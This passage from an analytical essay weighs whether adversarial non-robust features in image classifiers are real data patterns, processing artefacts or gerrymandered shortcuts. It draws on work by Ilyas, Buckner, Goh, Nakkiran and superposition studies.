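A single number is almost worthless as evidence, since it has the same sign as the label only 51.2 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 numbers is much better. Its mean is also 0.03*y*, but its noise has a standard deviation of only

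$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.01 .$$

The average has the wrong sign only if the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations against the label, so its sign correctly predicts the label 99.87 percent of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 against the label. The mean of the average moves from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and its accuracy falls to 0.13 percent. Each shift is only 6 percent of the standard deviation of the noise, so nobody could detect it by looking at one number. If we scale the average to have a variance of one, as Ilyas and colleagues do, its usefulness is about 0.95 before the attack and −0.95 after it, so it is a very useful but non-robust feature.

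Such an average could measure something ordinary. If a hall has 10,000 thermometers, each with a typical error of one degree, their average can show whether the hall is 0.03 degrees warmer or cooler than it should be, although no single thermometer can. Someone who shifted every reading by 0.06 degrees could reverse the result, but the hall's temperature would be no less real.

Nothing in the definition of the average resembles grue. It refers to no date, treats every number the same way, and does not join unrelated conditions. But not every non-robust feature is like this. Nakkiran points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on other inputs. So we cannot tell just from a feature being non-robust whether it is more like the average or more like grue.

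The example depends heavily on the noise being independent. If the noise in every pair of numbers had a correlation of 0.01, averaging would remove much less of it, and accuracy would drop from 99.87 percent to about 62 percent. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually far more strongly correlated. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) also warns against applying results from such simple data to photographs. In a problem with Gaussian noise like this, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data, which is not true of CIFAR-10. The calculation shows that a feature can be both lawful and fragile, but it does not show that the features in photographs are.

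### Why training favours many weak signs

Suppose the images in the example also contain one strong number, with a mean of *y* and a standard deviation of 0.5. By itself it predicts the label 97.7 percent of the time, and a shift of 0.06 lowers this only to 97.0 percent. We would choose the fragile average over this number if we judged the two features by their accuracy on unaltered images.

A network can use both robust and non-robust features. But Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that ordinary training can lead a network to rely mainly on non-robust features even when the robust ones would be enough. They consider images made of patches. A robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. A non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like faint traces of the cat's texture mixed into the background. The network has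 two layers and learns by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error.

When the starting weights are similar, the network's response to a feature at first grows at a rate that depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches that contain it. In one simulation, each image had one patch with a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches with a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the network learns the non-robust feature first. Once it classifies the training images correctly, little error remains to drive further learning, so the robust feature stays mostly unlearned. The network then labels new images almost perfectly, but an attacker can nearly always fool it by replacing the non-robust features with those of another class.

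Under adversarial training, the network begins in the same way, but as it comes to depend on the weak features, the attacker starts to cancel them. They then stop reducing the error, and the network learns the robust feature instead. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives a related explanation, that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features because each feature the attacker flips adds to the error.

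The theorem assumes that the weak features have a much larger sum than the robust ones. If the robust feature in the simulation had a strength of 3, its sum would be 27, and it would grow faster than the non-robust one. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and two collections of digit images, Li and Li found that ordinary training mainly produced non-robust features there too. This makes the assumption more plausible, although the proof covers only a two-layer network. The result explains why a network would use non-robust features if photographs contain them, but it gives no independent reason to think that they do.

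### Colours and proteins

Buckner compares non-robust features to the extra colours that many birds can see because they have four types of colour-detecting cell. Plumage that looks plain and dark to a person may have a striking pattern to another bird, and that pattern may help explain why a mating display succeeds. The pattern depends on the light the feathers reflect, which people can measure with instruments, so we have no reason to call it unreal just because our eyes cannot detect it. The comparison offers a reply to a critic who accepts that non-robust features predict labels but doubts that a pattern nobody can see is a real property of the photographed things.

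Whether such a pattern is robust depends on whether the permitted changes must be invisible to people or to birds. Suppose an attacker may alter a bird in any way that people cannot see. A clear coating that absorbs ultraviolet light might hide the pattern from other birds, so by this standard the pattern is non-robust. If the changes had to be invisible to birds, the attacker could not use the coating, because birds would see the difference. Ilyas and colleagues similarly call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people choose the standard of similarity by which the features are fragile.

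The comparison shows that imperceptible features can be real, but biologists have more evidence for the birds' colours than anyone has for the features in CIFAR-10. Biologists can measure the reflected light, identify the cells that respond to it and study its effect on mating. The main evidence for the non-robust features is that they help predict the dataset's ten labels.

Buckner's scientific example was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and there are far too many possible shapes to search them all. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted these shapes about 15 percent more accurately than expert scientists in its first international competition. Buckner speculated in 2020 that such networks succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the whole chain. These might resemble non-robust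 features in being useful for prediction but beyond human understanding. He suggested that if scientists could manipulate a fingerprint to produce a particular fold, this would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not a by-product of the network's processing.

Later work supports only part of this speculation. The fingerprint research that Buckner cited was about how proteins bind to one another after they have folded. AlphaFold 2, which followed at the end of 2020, is far more accurate than its predecessor and relies heavily on comparisons between related proteins. These comparisons show which positions in the chain tend to mutate together, and biologists already knew that such positions are often in contact in the folded protein. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported that AlphaFold 2 could rank candidate shapes accurately without those comparisons, which they took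 as evidence that it had also learned to approximate the energy of a folded protein. So the network seems to track something real, but scientists already knew that energy was relevant.

There is also some evidence of fragility. Sumit Kumar Jha and colleagues found in 2021 that small changes to some sequences made RoseTTAFold, a similar network, predict a radically different shape, although changes that small seldom have much effect on real proteins. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. But to support Buckner's comparison, someone would also have to show that the features behind these errors help the network predict the shapes of ordinary proteins.

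## The view that non-robust features are processing artefacts

A pattern can support good predictions about things without being a property of those things. Buckner, who first connected adversarial examples with Goodman's riddle, argued in 2020 that some non-robust features may be patterns of this sort. Critics of neural networks had treated the features as noise, and defenders as real signals in the data. Signal processing supplies a third category, the *artefact*, which is a systematic pattern that a processing method produces when it interacts with the world. Unlike noise, an artefact recurs in new data and so can be reliable evidence, but people who do not know where it comes from can easily misread it.

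Buckner experienced such a pattern while cycling in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a migraine aura, a blind spot with a jagged edge that slowly spreads across the field of vision. He had no visual migraines elsewhere in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. But his visual cortex produced the jagged edge in response to the flicker, so the edge was not a feature of the forest.

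An artefact can become more useful once people understand its origin. When a train approaches at 30 metres per second, a listener on the platform hears its 400-hertz horn at about 439 hertz, and the pitch drops to about 368 hertz as the train moves away. The horn itself seems to have changed, but someone who knows about the Doppler effect can calculate the train's speed from the two pitches. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

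### An overshoot that more terms do not remove

Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a repeating signal by adding up sine waves of different frequencies, a sum known as a Fourier series. Take a square wave that stays at 1 for half a second, drops to −1 for half a second, and then jumps back to 1. With $K$ sine waves, the approximation at a time $t$ seconds after an upward jump is

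$$S_K(t)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sin\big(2\pi(2k-1)t\big)}{2k-1}.$$

The true wave is exactly 1 just after the jump, but the sum rises above 1 before it settles.

| Number of sine waves | Height of the first peak | Excess, as a share of the jump from −1 to 1 | Time of the peak after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 13.66% | 0.25 s |
| 5 | 1.182 | 9.12% | 0.05 s |
| 25 | 1.179 | 8.96% | 0.01 s |
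| 125 | 1.179 | 8.95% | 0.002 s |

Adding sine waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height settles at about 9 percent of the jump. The peak always comes $1/(4K)$ seconds after the jump, so an engineer who knows $K$ can use it to find exactly when the jump occurred, but would get about 1.18 instead of 1 if they used it to read the height of the wave. In MRI scans of the spine, the same effect can look like syringomyelia, a condition in which a cavity forms in the spinal cord.

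We therefore cannot tell from predictive success whether a pattern is an artefact. The overshoot is not part of the original wave, but it depends on the wave and so carries information about it. Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that non-robust features carry information about the labels of new photographs, but this would also be true if the features were artefacts.

Buckner wants an explanation of non-robust features like the one researchers have found for a known artefact of image generators. Early generators often covered their pictures with a faint checkerboard. They enlarged an image by moving a small filter across a finer grid in steps and adding up the results. If the filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring positions overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel receives two contributions and the pixels in between receive one. Researchers traced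 the checkerboard to the size of the steps, and reduced it by enlarging the image first and applying the filter afterwards.

### Sorting features and testing their origin

In the journal version of his paper, later in 2020, he proposed sorting features in three stages. Researchers would first separate features that predict reliably from those that do not, which they already do by testing networks on held-out data. They would then separate the predictive features that people can understand from those they cannot. Finally, they would divide the incomprehensible features into artefacts and patterns that really are in the data but only a non-human system can detect. He recommended being more suspicious of the artefacts, at least until someone could explain and control them.

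In the second stage, he treats "incomprehensible" and "non-robust" as equivalent, which the earlier watermark example contradicts. The third stage should also cover features that people understand, such as a lens flare, which is easy to see in a photograph but is an artefact of the lens.

Researchers could identify artefacts by working out which design or training choices produce which features, as they did for the checkerboard. Goh had already described two types of useful non-robust feature, and Buckner hoped that others would find the conditions that produce each.

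Buckner also recommended *triangulation*, a method from sociology. Sociologists have no fully trustworthy way to survey people, so they ask the same question by several different methods and trust an answer more when they all support it. Researchers could likewise train many kinds of network on the same data and look for features that appear in all of them. But, as he recognised, we don't know which aspects of a network to vary until we know which ones produce artefacts. Someone who approximated the square wave with 25 and then 125 sine waves would find an overshoot of almost the same height both times, and might conclude that it was real. It disappears only with a different kind of change, such as giving less weight to the higher frequencies when summing the waves.

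Triangulating across networks also cannot expose artefacts that were in the data before any network processed them. If the dog owners' phones sharpened every photograph, as in the earlier example of the texture *f*, every type of network could find the same texture. An investigator would also need to vary the cameras.

In the preprint, Buckner proposed a further test of whether changing the feature would change anything else in the world. The test goes back to a principle in Plato's *Sophist*, often paraphrased as "to be is to have causal power". Medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the forest, but changing the colour of a surface can greatly alter how much of the sun's heat it absorbs. Colour can therefore pass the test even though it depends partly on the observer. Buckner doubted that every real feature must pass, because some sciences rely on patterns that hold across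 many situations but nobody can manipulate.

His doubt seems justified. A rash is good evidence of measles, but a cream that removed the rash would not cure the disease. Clipping a dog's coat might likewise change the texture *f*, but the animal would still be a dog. The test works for causes, but most features that identify things in photographs are more like symptoms. We can learn more about these by keeping the object fixed and changing the method, as in the earlier test with several phones. Even then, a feature that disappears is not always an artefact, since a worse camera can also lose real detail.

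### More features than dimensions

Superposition is probably the best current candidate to explain where networks' artefacts come from. A layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, provided that most features are absent from most inputs. They also suggested that the overlap might make networks vulnerable to attack.

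To read how strongly a feature is present, the network measures how far the arrow extends in that feature's direction. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and its direction is an arrow $v_i$ of length 1, then

$$\text{reading of feature } j \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is the *interference* from other features. The product $v_i\cdot v_j$ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions.

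Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart like the points of a star. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, it reads 1. The features on either side of it, 2 and 5, each read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. Now suppose that features 2 and 5 are present, each with a strength of 1, and feature 1 is absent. Feature 1 gets 0.31 from each of them and reads 0.62. Features 2 and 5 point in nearly opposite directions, so they mostly cancel each other and each read only 0.19. After the subtraction, feature 1 still has a positive reading although it is absent, and features 2 and 5 read zero although they are present.

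If features 2 and 5 rarely occur together in ordinary images, the network seldom makes this mistake, but an attacker can produce the combination deliberately. With more dimensions, the attacker can spread the change over many features. Suppose 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, so that two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. An attacker who changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with a target can raise the target's reading about 2.2 times as much as the same total change could if all the directions were at right angles. Four-fifths of the increase comes from features other than the target.

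This looks like an artefact, because the interference is systematic and comes from how the network compresses its inputs and which features tend to occur in them.

### Experiments on small networks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, tests this explanation with a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them. The network stores more features when each is present less often, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by changing the data. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present from 10 to 100 percent of the time, and attacked each version with changes a tenth of the size of an average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

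Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, which could have affected the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this would have hidden the effect, since inputs with fewer active features should give an attacker fewer routes through the network. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. The robust networks resisted attack even better than expected from their level of superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

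Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack should succeed best. Their network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most evidence, but must first compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the best attack changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

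$$v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j).$$

Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, −0.71). To change the answer from 1 to 2, the attacker should change the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to class 3, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. If class 3 instead had the direction (0.71, 0.71), the attacker would not change the evidence for it. Someone who saw only the altered inputs might mistake the first attack for random noise, although it follows from how the network stores its classes.

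A standard attack program, which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error, found nearly the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Networks became much easier to attack as the number of classes per dimension increased, as their accuracy under attack shows:

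| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Stevinson and colleagues also counted the attacks that changed the network's answer without changing which class really had the most evidence. When the network had one dimension per class, they found none in 1,000 attempts.

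The same theory can explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When evidence for different classes occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks on one network worked on another. When the experimenters built strong correlations into the evidence, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. This makes triangulation harder, because networks that learn from the same data may share an artefact.

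### Another reading of the mislabelled photographs

In the main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a second network learned to recognise ordinary cats from altered photographs of other things labelled "cat". They concluded that the attack used to alter the photographs had added fragile patterns that real cats also have. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the attack adds interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

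They do not spell this out, but the example of 100 features in 20 dimensions suggests how it could work. An attack towards "cat" changes the cat feature most, but it also changes many others, only because they overlap with the cat feature in the first network. A second network trained on the altered photographs would learn to associate all of these changes with the label. Photographs of real cats would contain the cat feature, though not the whole combination, so the second network should do better than chance. This also fits Nakkiran's finding that a new network learned almost nothing useful from attacks that fooled only one network. Those attacks may have relied almost entirely on interference peculiar to that network.

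The two accounts differ on where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to a pattern in the data itself. If superposition is responsible, the cat feature may be ordinary, and only the network's reading of it is fragile. So Stevinson and colleagues say that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it interferes with. In the formal definition of a non-robust feature, *f* would then be the network's reading, which combines the real strength of a property with interference, as the Fourier sum combines the square wave with an overshoot. Both accounts predict that the second network will succeed, so the experiment does not decide between them.

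### Evidence from image classifiers

Experimenters choose the features of a small artificial network, but they have to infer those of a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis did this for ResNet18, a standard network trained on ImageNet, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's internal numbers from a few directions selected from a large set. This should be harder when the first network has more superposition, because there are more features to find and they overlap more. The autoencoder made smaller errors, with the same number of active directions, for versions of ResNet18 trained to resist stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis infer that these versions had less superposition.

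They could think of no other explanation for the smaller errors, but that is fairly weak support, since training against attacks may simplify a network's internal numbers in some other way. They also could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could show at most that robust training reduces superposition there, not that reducing superposition would make the network robust.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment. They trained vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images, with a narrow layer just before the output that forced the ten classes to share between two and ten dimensions. With two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of attacks. For instance, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual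 side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and fell to 0.16 with ten.

Widening the layer hardly made the networks more robust, though it should have helped a great deal if this overlap were the main cause of their vulnerability. As the layer went from two dimensions to ten, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent, while accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 58 to 89 percent. Stevinson and colleagues point out that resistance to ordinary blurring and noise did improve along with normal accuracy, so the vulnerability to attack was not just due to too little capacity. But the same figures suggest that interference in the final layer mostly determined what form the attacks took rather than whether they succeeded. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient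 for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

There is also evidence against the claim that training for robustness generally reduces superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a layer effectively uses. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder, the effective number is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

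Eight equally active features count as eight. If one feature has half the activity and four others have an eighth each, the five together count as four. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

Training against attacks raised this number in some cases and lowered it in others. In small networks that had to distinguish only two classes, it as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60 percent. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deepest ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks short of capacity lose features.

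This could be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's result, since telling apart ImageNet's 1,000 classes is demanding for a network as small as ResNet18. However, if networks can become more robust while superposition increases, reducing superposition cannot be the general reason such training works. A defender of the theory could reply that the amount of superposition matters less than how the features are arranged, and that the added features may interfere less harmfully. Bereska and colleagues' measure would not detect this. It also depends on the quality and settings of the autoencoder, so they recommend using it to compare networks, not as a literal count of features.

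### Whether artefacts depend on a purpose

People often define an artefact as an unwanted pattern that processing introduces. On this definition, the same pattern can be an artefact for one person and not for another. J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he wanted the future to look too bright for the camera, and Buckner accepts that these flares are not artefacts. He adds that the Gibbs overshoot could help someone measure heart rate from an electrical recording, but could cause a serious mistake if used to set a pacemaker's voltage. He responds that we need to understand a pattern's origin before we can decide whether it suits our purpose.

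Buckner thinks the problem is especially hard for adversarial examples. People usually create them only to make humans and networks disagree, so he suspects there is often no fact about what they depict. This may be true of images that a program generated from scratch. It seems false of the altered panda, because that image began as a photograph of a panda, and small changes to the pixels did not make it a photograph of a gibbon.

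If "artefact" meant only "unwanted pattern", the category would not help with Goodman's problem, since we would have to decide whether to rely on a feature before we could classify it. Buckner's initial causal definition avoids this problem, because cutting off the sum of sine waves produces an overshoot whether or not anyone wants one. But taken literally, the definition covers too much, since a picture of a dog's snout is also a systematic pattern that arises when a lens and a sensor interact with the world.

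We can avoid both problems by calling a pattern an artefact only in relation to a particular claim. The overshoot is an artefact if we use it to measure the height of the wave, because the extra height comes from the method, but it is good evidence of when the wave jumped. Likewise, if a phone's software produces the texture *f*, then *f* is an artefact as a sign of dogs but not as a sign of the phone. Our purposes determine which claim interests us, but once we have chosen one, it is a matter of fact whether the pattern comes from what the claim is about or from the way we observed it.

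An artefact in this sense can still be projectible. We can expect the same overshoot after the next jump in any square wave that we process in the same way, but the prediction fails when the method changes. A non-robust feature can likewise be an artefact and still be fit for induction, and if we know how it arises, we can work out which changes would make it unreliable.

Interference in a network might have a use of this kind. Gorton and Lewis found that, in the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary photograph activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, while one altered by a strong, many-step attack activated about 351. The extra activity is misleading about what the photograph shows, but it could be evidence that someone has tampered with it. Counting active features would not reveal every attack, since a simpler one-step method raised the average only to 128.

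## The view that non-robust features are gerrymandered shortcuts

A feature can predict the labels of new photographs, as the non-robust features in the relabelling experiments did, and still be a poor choice for induction. Critics have suggested that it might combine a good feature with something irrelevant, or that it might help only networks that train in one particular way. Others have found adversarial examples that seem to involve no feature of the photographs at all.

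### Ensembles and containments

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in the simplest setting, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. Let $a$ be the list of weights, $\lVert a\rVert$ its length, and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of the sum across images. If an attacker may move an image by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$, the feature's usefulness under attack is

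$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;-\;\epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sigma_a}.$$

The average on the left is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the attacker can subtract at most the amount on the right. A feature is therefore fragile if images vary little along it.

Goh split the photographs of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10 into separate patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The fine patterns were more fragile than the broad ones but also less useful, and no single pattern stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh found two ways to combine patterns into features that were both.

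An *ensemble* pools many weak, fragile patterns $a_1, a_2, \dots$ into one useful feature:

$$a_{\text{ensemble}}=\sum_i s_i\,a_i .$$

Here $s_i$ is +1 if pattern $i$ tends to have the same sign as the label, and −1 if it tends to have the opposite sign. A *containment* mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one, in proportions set by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$a_{\text{containment}}=\alpha\,a_{\text{robust}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{fragile}} .$$

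Suppose a robust pattern has a usefulness of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 9, while an unrelated, useless pattern has a standard deviation of 1. Both weight vectors have length 1. An attacker with $\epsilon=2$ lowers the robust pattern's usefulness only to 0.68. If we add the two patterns, with a weight of $\alpha=0.1$ on the robust one and 0.9 on the useless one, they contribute equally to the variation of the sum. This mixture has a usefulness of 0.64 on unaltered images and −0.79 under attack, so it is a useful, non-robust feature.

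Buckner thought scientists might want to keep ensembles but that containments are gerrymandered in the same way as grue. (He described ensembles as robust, but Goh built them as examples of non-robust features.) He reasoned that we can always replace a containment with a more reliable feature that predicts at least as well. In the example, we would drop the useless pattern. We cannot do this with an ensemble such as the average of 10,000 noisy numbers, because each number is almost worthless by itself.

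The containment is only partly like grue. Grue has fit the evidence so far as well as green has, but the containment already predicts less accurately than its robust part on unaltered images, so ordinary evidence counts against it. The non-robust feature that Nakkiran described is more like grue, because it agrees with a robust feature on all the data.

Buckner's test avoids one difficulty that defeated the ban on compound predicates. Call the robust pattern $r$ and the useless one $u$, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The containment is $(r+u)/\sqrt2$, and its partner, $(r-u)/\sqrt2$, is just as useful and just as fragile. Someone who took these two as basic would regard $r$ as the compound, a small ensemble, because adding them and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $r$. But $r$ is more useful and more robust than either of them in both vocabularies. The test compares how features perform,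 not how we define them, although its result for robustness depends on which changes we let the attacker make.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that containments could not have produced their result with permuted labels. If the first network had relied on containments, the attack that made it classify dogs as frogs would have reversed only the useless part of each containment. The robust part would still have indicated a dog, so the second network would have learned to classify dogs as frogs. Instead, it gave ordinary photographs their correct label far more often than the permuted one. This is a good argument that the first network used some non-robust features that were not containments, though it may have used containments as well. Goh considers finding a concise definition that separates containments from other non-robust features an open problem.

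### Training without labels

Li and colleagues object that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of non-robust features only for supervised learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that can make a network give whatever label an attacker wants. A backdoor pattern can be useful for classification without containing any information about the objects in the pictures. Li and colleagues propose that truly useful features, such as those people rely on, should help with many kinds of training.

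To test this, they rebuilt the training photographs much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, once with a network trained to resist attacks and once with an ordinary supervised network. They used the robust network to make a dataset with robust features. With the ordinary network they allowed only very slight changes, so a picture that still looked like a truck might have the label "cat" and the non-robust features of a cat.

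They then trained new networks on each collection. Besides supervised learning, they used three methods that set the network a task without labels:

- In *contrastive learning*, the network receives two randomly altered versions of each picture, and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other pictures.
- In *masked image modelling*, the network fills in hidden parts of each picture.
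- In *diffusion* training, the network estimates the random noise that someone has added to each picture.

Afterwards they kept each network fixed, trained a simple classifier on its internal numbers using the labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. For a collection of features $g$ and a training method $T$, they define *relative usefulness* as

$$RU(g,T)=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on } g}{\text{accuracy after training on the original photographs}} .$$

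A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the methods. The table gives the scores for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
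| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Lowest | 0.791 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues print 0.672 and 0.134 as the lowest scores for Tiny-ImageNet, but these do not match the other entries in their table.

The non-robust features in CIFAR-10 were slightly more useful than the robust ones in training with labels, but much less useful in training without labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, not real features.

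The Tiny-ImageNet figures fit this description better than the CIFAR-10 ones. One of their contrastive networks classified 78.5 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. If that is the right baseline, a relative score of 0.433 means an accuracy of about 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Some of the accuracy above chance may come from traces of visible features that the procedure added by accident, as happened with the randomly labelled photographs in the earlier experiments.

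The pattern also holds in the other direction. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.7 percent. So contrastive learning, like supervised learning, has non-robust features of its own. But such features are not always specific to one method. Those from a masked-image network were almost as useful for contrastive learning (21.7 percent) as for masked modelling itself (22.2 percent).

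Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design, whereas an attack on one supervised network usually worked on supervised networks of other designs. When Li and colleagues altered photographs to disrupt the task a contrastive network was trained on, its accuracy as a classifier fell only from 78.5 to 70.3 percent. When they left out the random alterations and extra layers that contrastive training uses, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal numbers away from their original values, lowered it to 33.2 percent. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the distinction between methods is a matter of degree.

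Later work suggests that fragility does not depend on training with labels. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked seven ImageNet networks that learned their features without labels and one that learned them with labels. The supervised network lost 55 percent of its accuracy, and the others lost 46 to 57 percent. They conclude that networks trained without labels are generally more robust, but the difference is modest. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues if each method produces its own fragile features.

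Another follow-up, *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), tested attacks designed for neural networks on classifiers whose hand-engineered features record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. It reports that these features provided no defence. Some attacks must therefore exploit more than the peculiarities of neural networks, although the classifiers with hand-engineered features also learn from labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) points out that Li and colleagues studied only deliberately altered images, and asks whether non-robust features also mislead networks on ordinary photographs.

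### Blind spots in a single network

Some adversarial examples may not involve features of the data at all. Nakkiran noticed that a standard attack can add real features by accident. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns "dog" into "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, he used ten other networks trained for the same task, and adjusted each image $x$ to minimise

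$$L(f,x,\text{target label})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,\text{true label}).$$

Here $L$ measures how far a network is from giving the stated label. The attack pushes the network $f$ towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, at the right one.

When the change to each pixel value was limited, the standard attack fooled its intended network 99.6 percent of the time, and Nakkiran's attack did so 98.6 percent of the time. But the standard attack also made a newly trained network output the target label 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for Nakkiran's.

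Nakkiran also built a set of images that he thought contained no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image was almost all black or almost all white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can classify these images even after an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of them was robust after one pass through the data. After it had been trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost all test images. Memorising the mislabelled images had apparently made it vulnerable.

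Networks with such blind spots resemble Goodman's example more closely than containments do. They follow a sensible rule on ordinary images but depart from it on images that nobody would normally encounter, so ordinary tests do not detect the departure.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Jennifer Crawford and colleagues, offers a way to measure how much an attack relies on features of the data. They train four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked one but different random starting weights. Networks trained this way tend to rely on the same features, so an attack that changes those features should affect all the networks.

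For each image, they average the probabilities that the four networks give to each label. Let $p$ be the averages before the attack, $q$ the averages afterwards, and $m$ the midpoint between the two. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* between $p$ and $q$ is

$$JS(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\frac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}} ,$$

where the sums run over the labels $c$. They divide this by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the image, from the other networks' point of view, as much as replacing it with a picture of the other class. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a blind spot.

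Suppose the four networks on average give a photograph a 95 percent probability of being a dog and a 5 percent probability of being a cat, and that ordinary dog and cat pictures are 0.9 apart. If an attack changes the averages to 10 and 90 percent, the attack's score is about 0.88. If it changes them only to 94 and 6 percent, the score is about 0.02, even if the attacked network now classifies the photograph as a cat.

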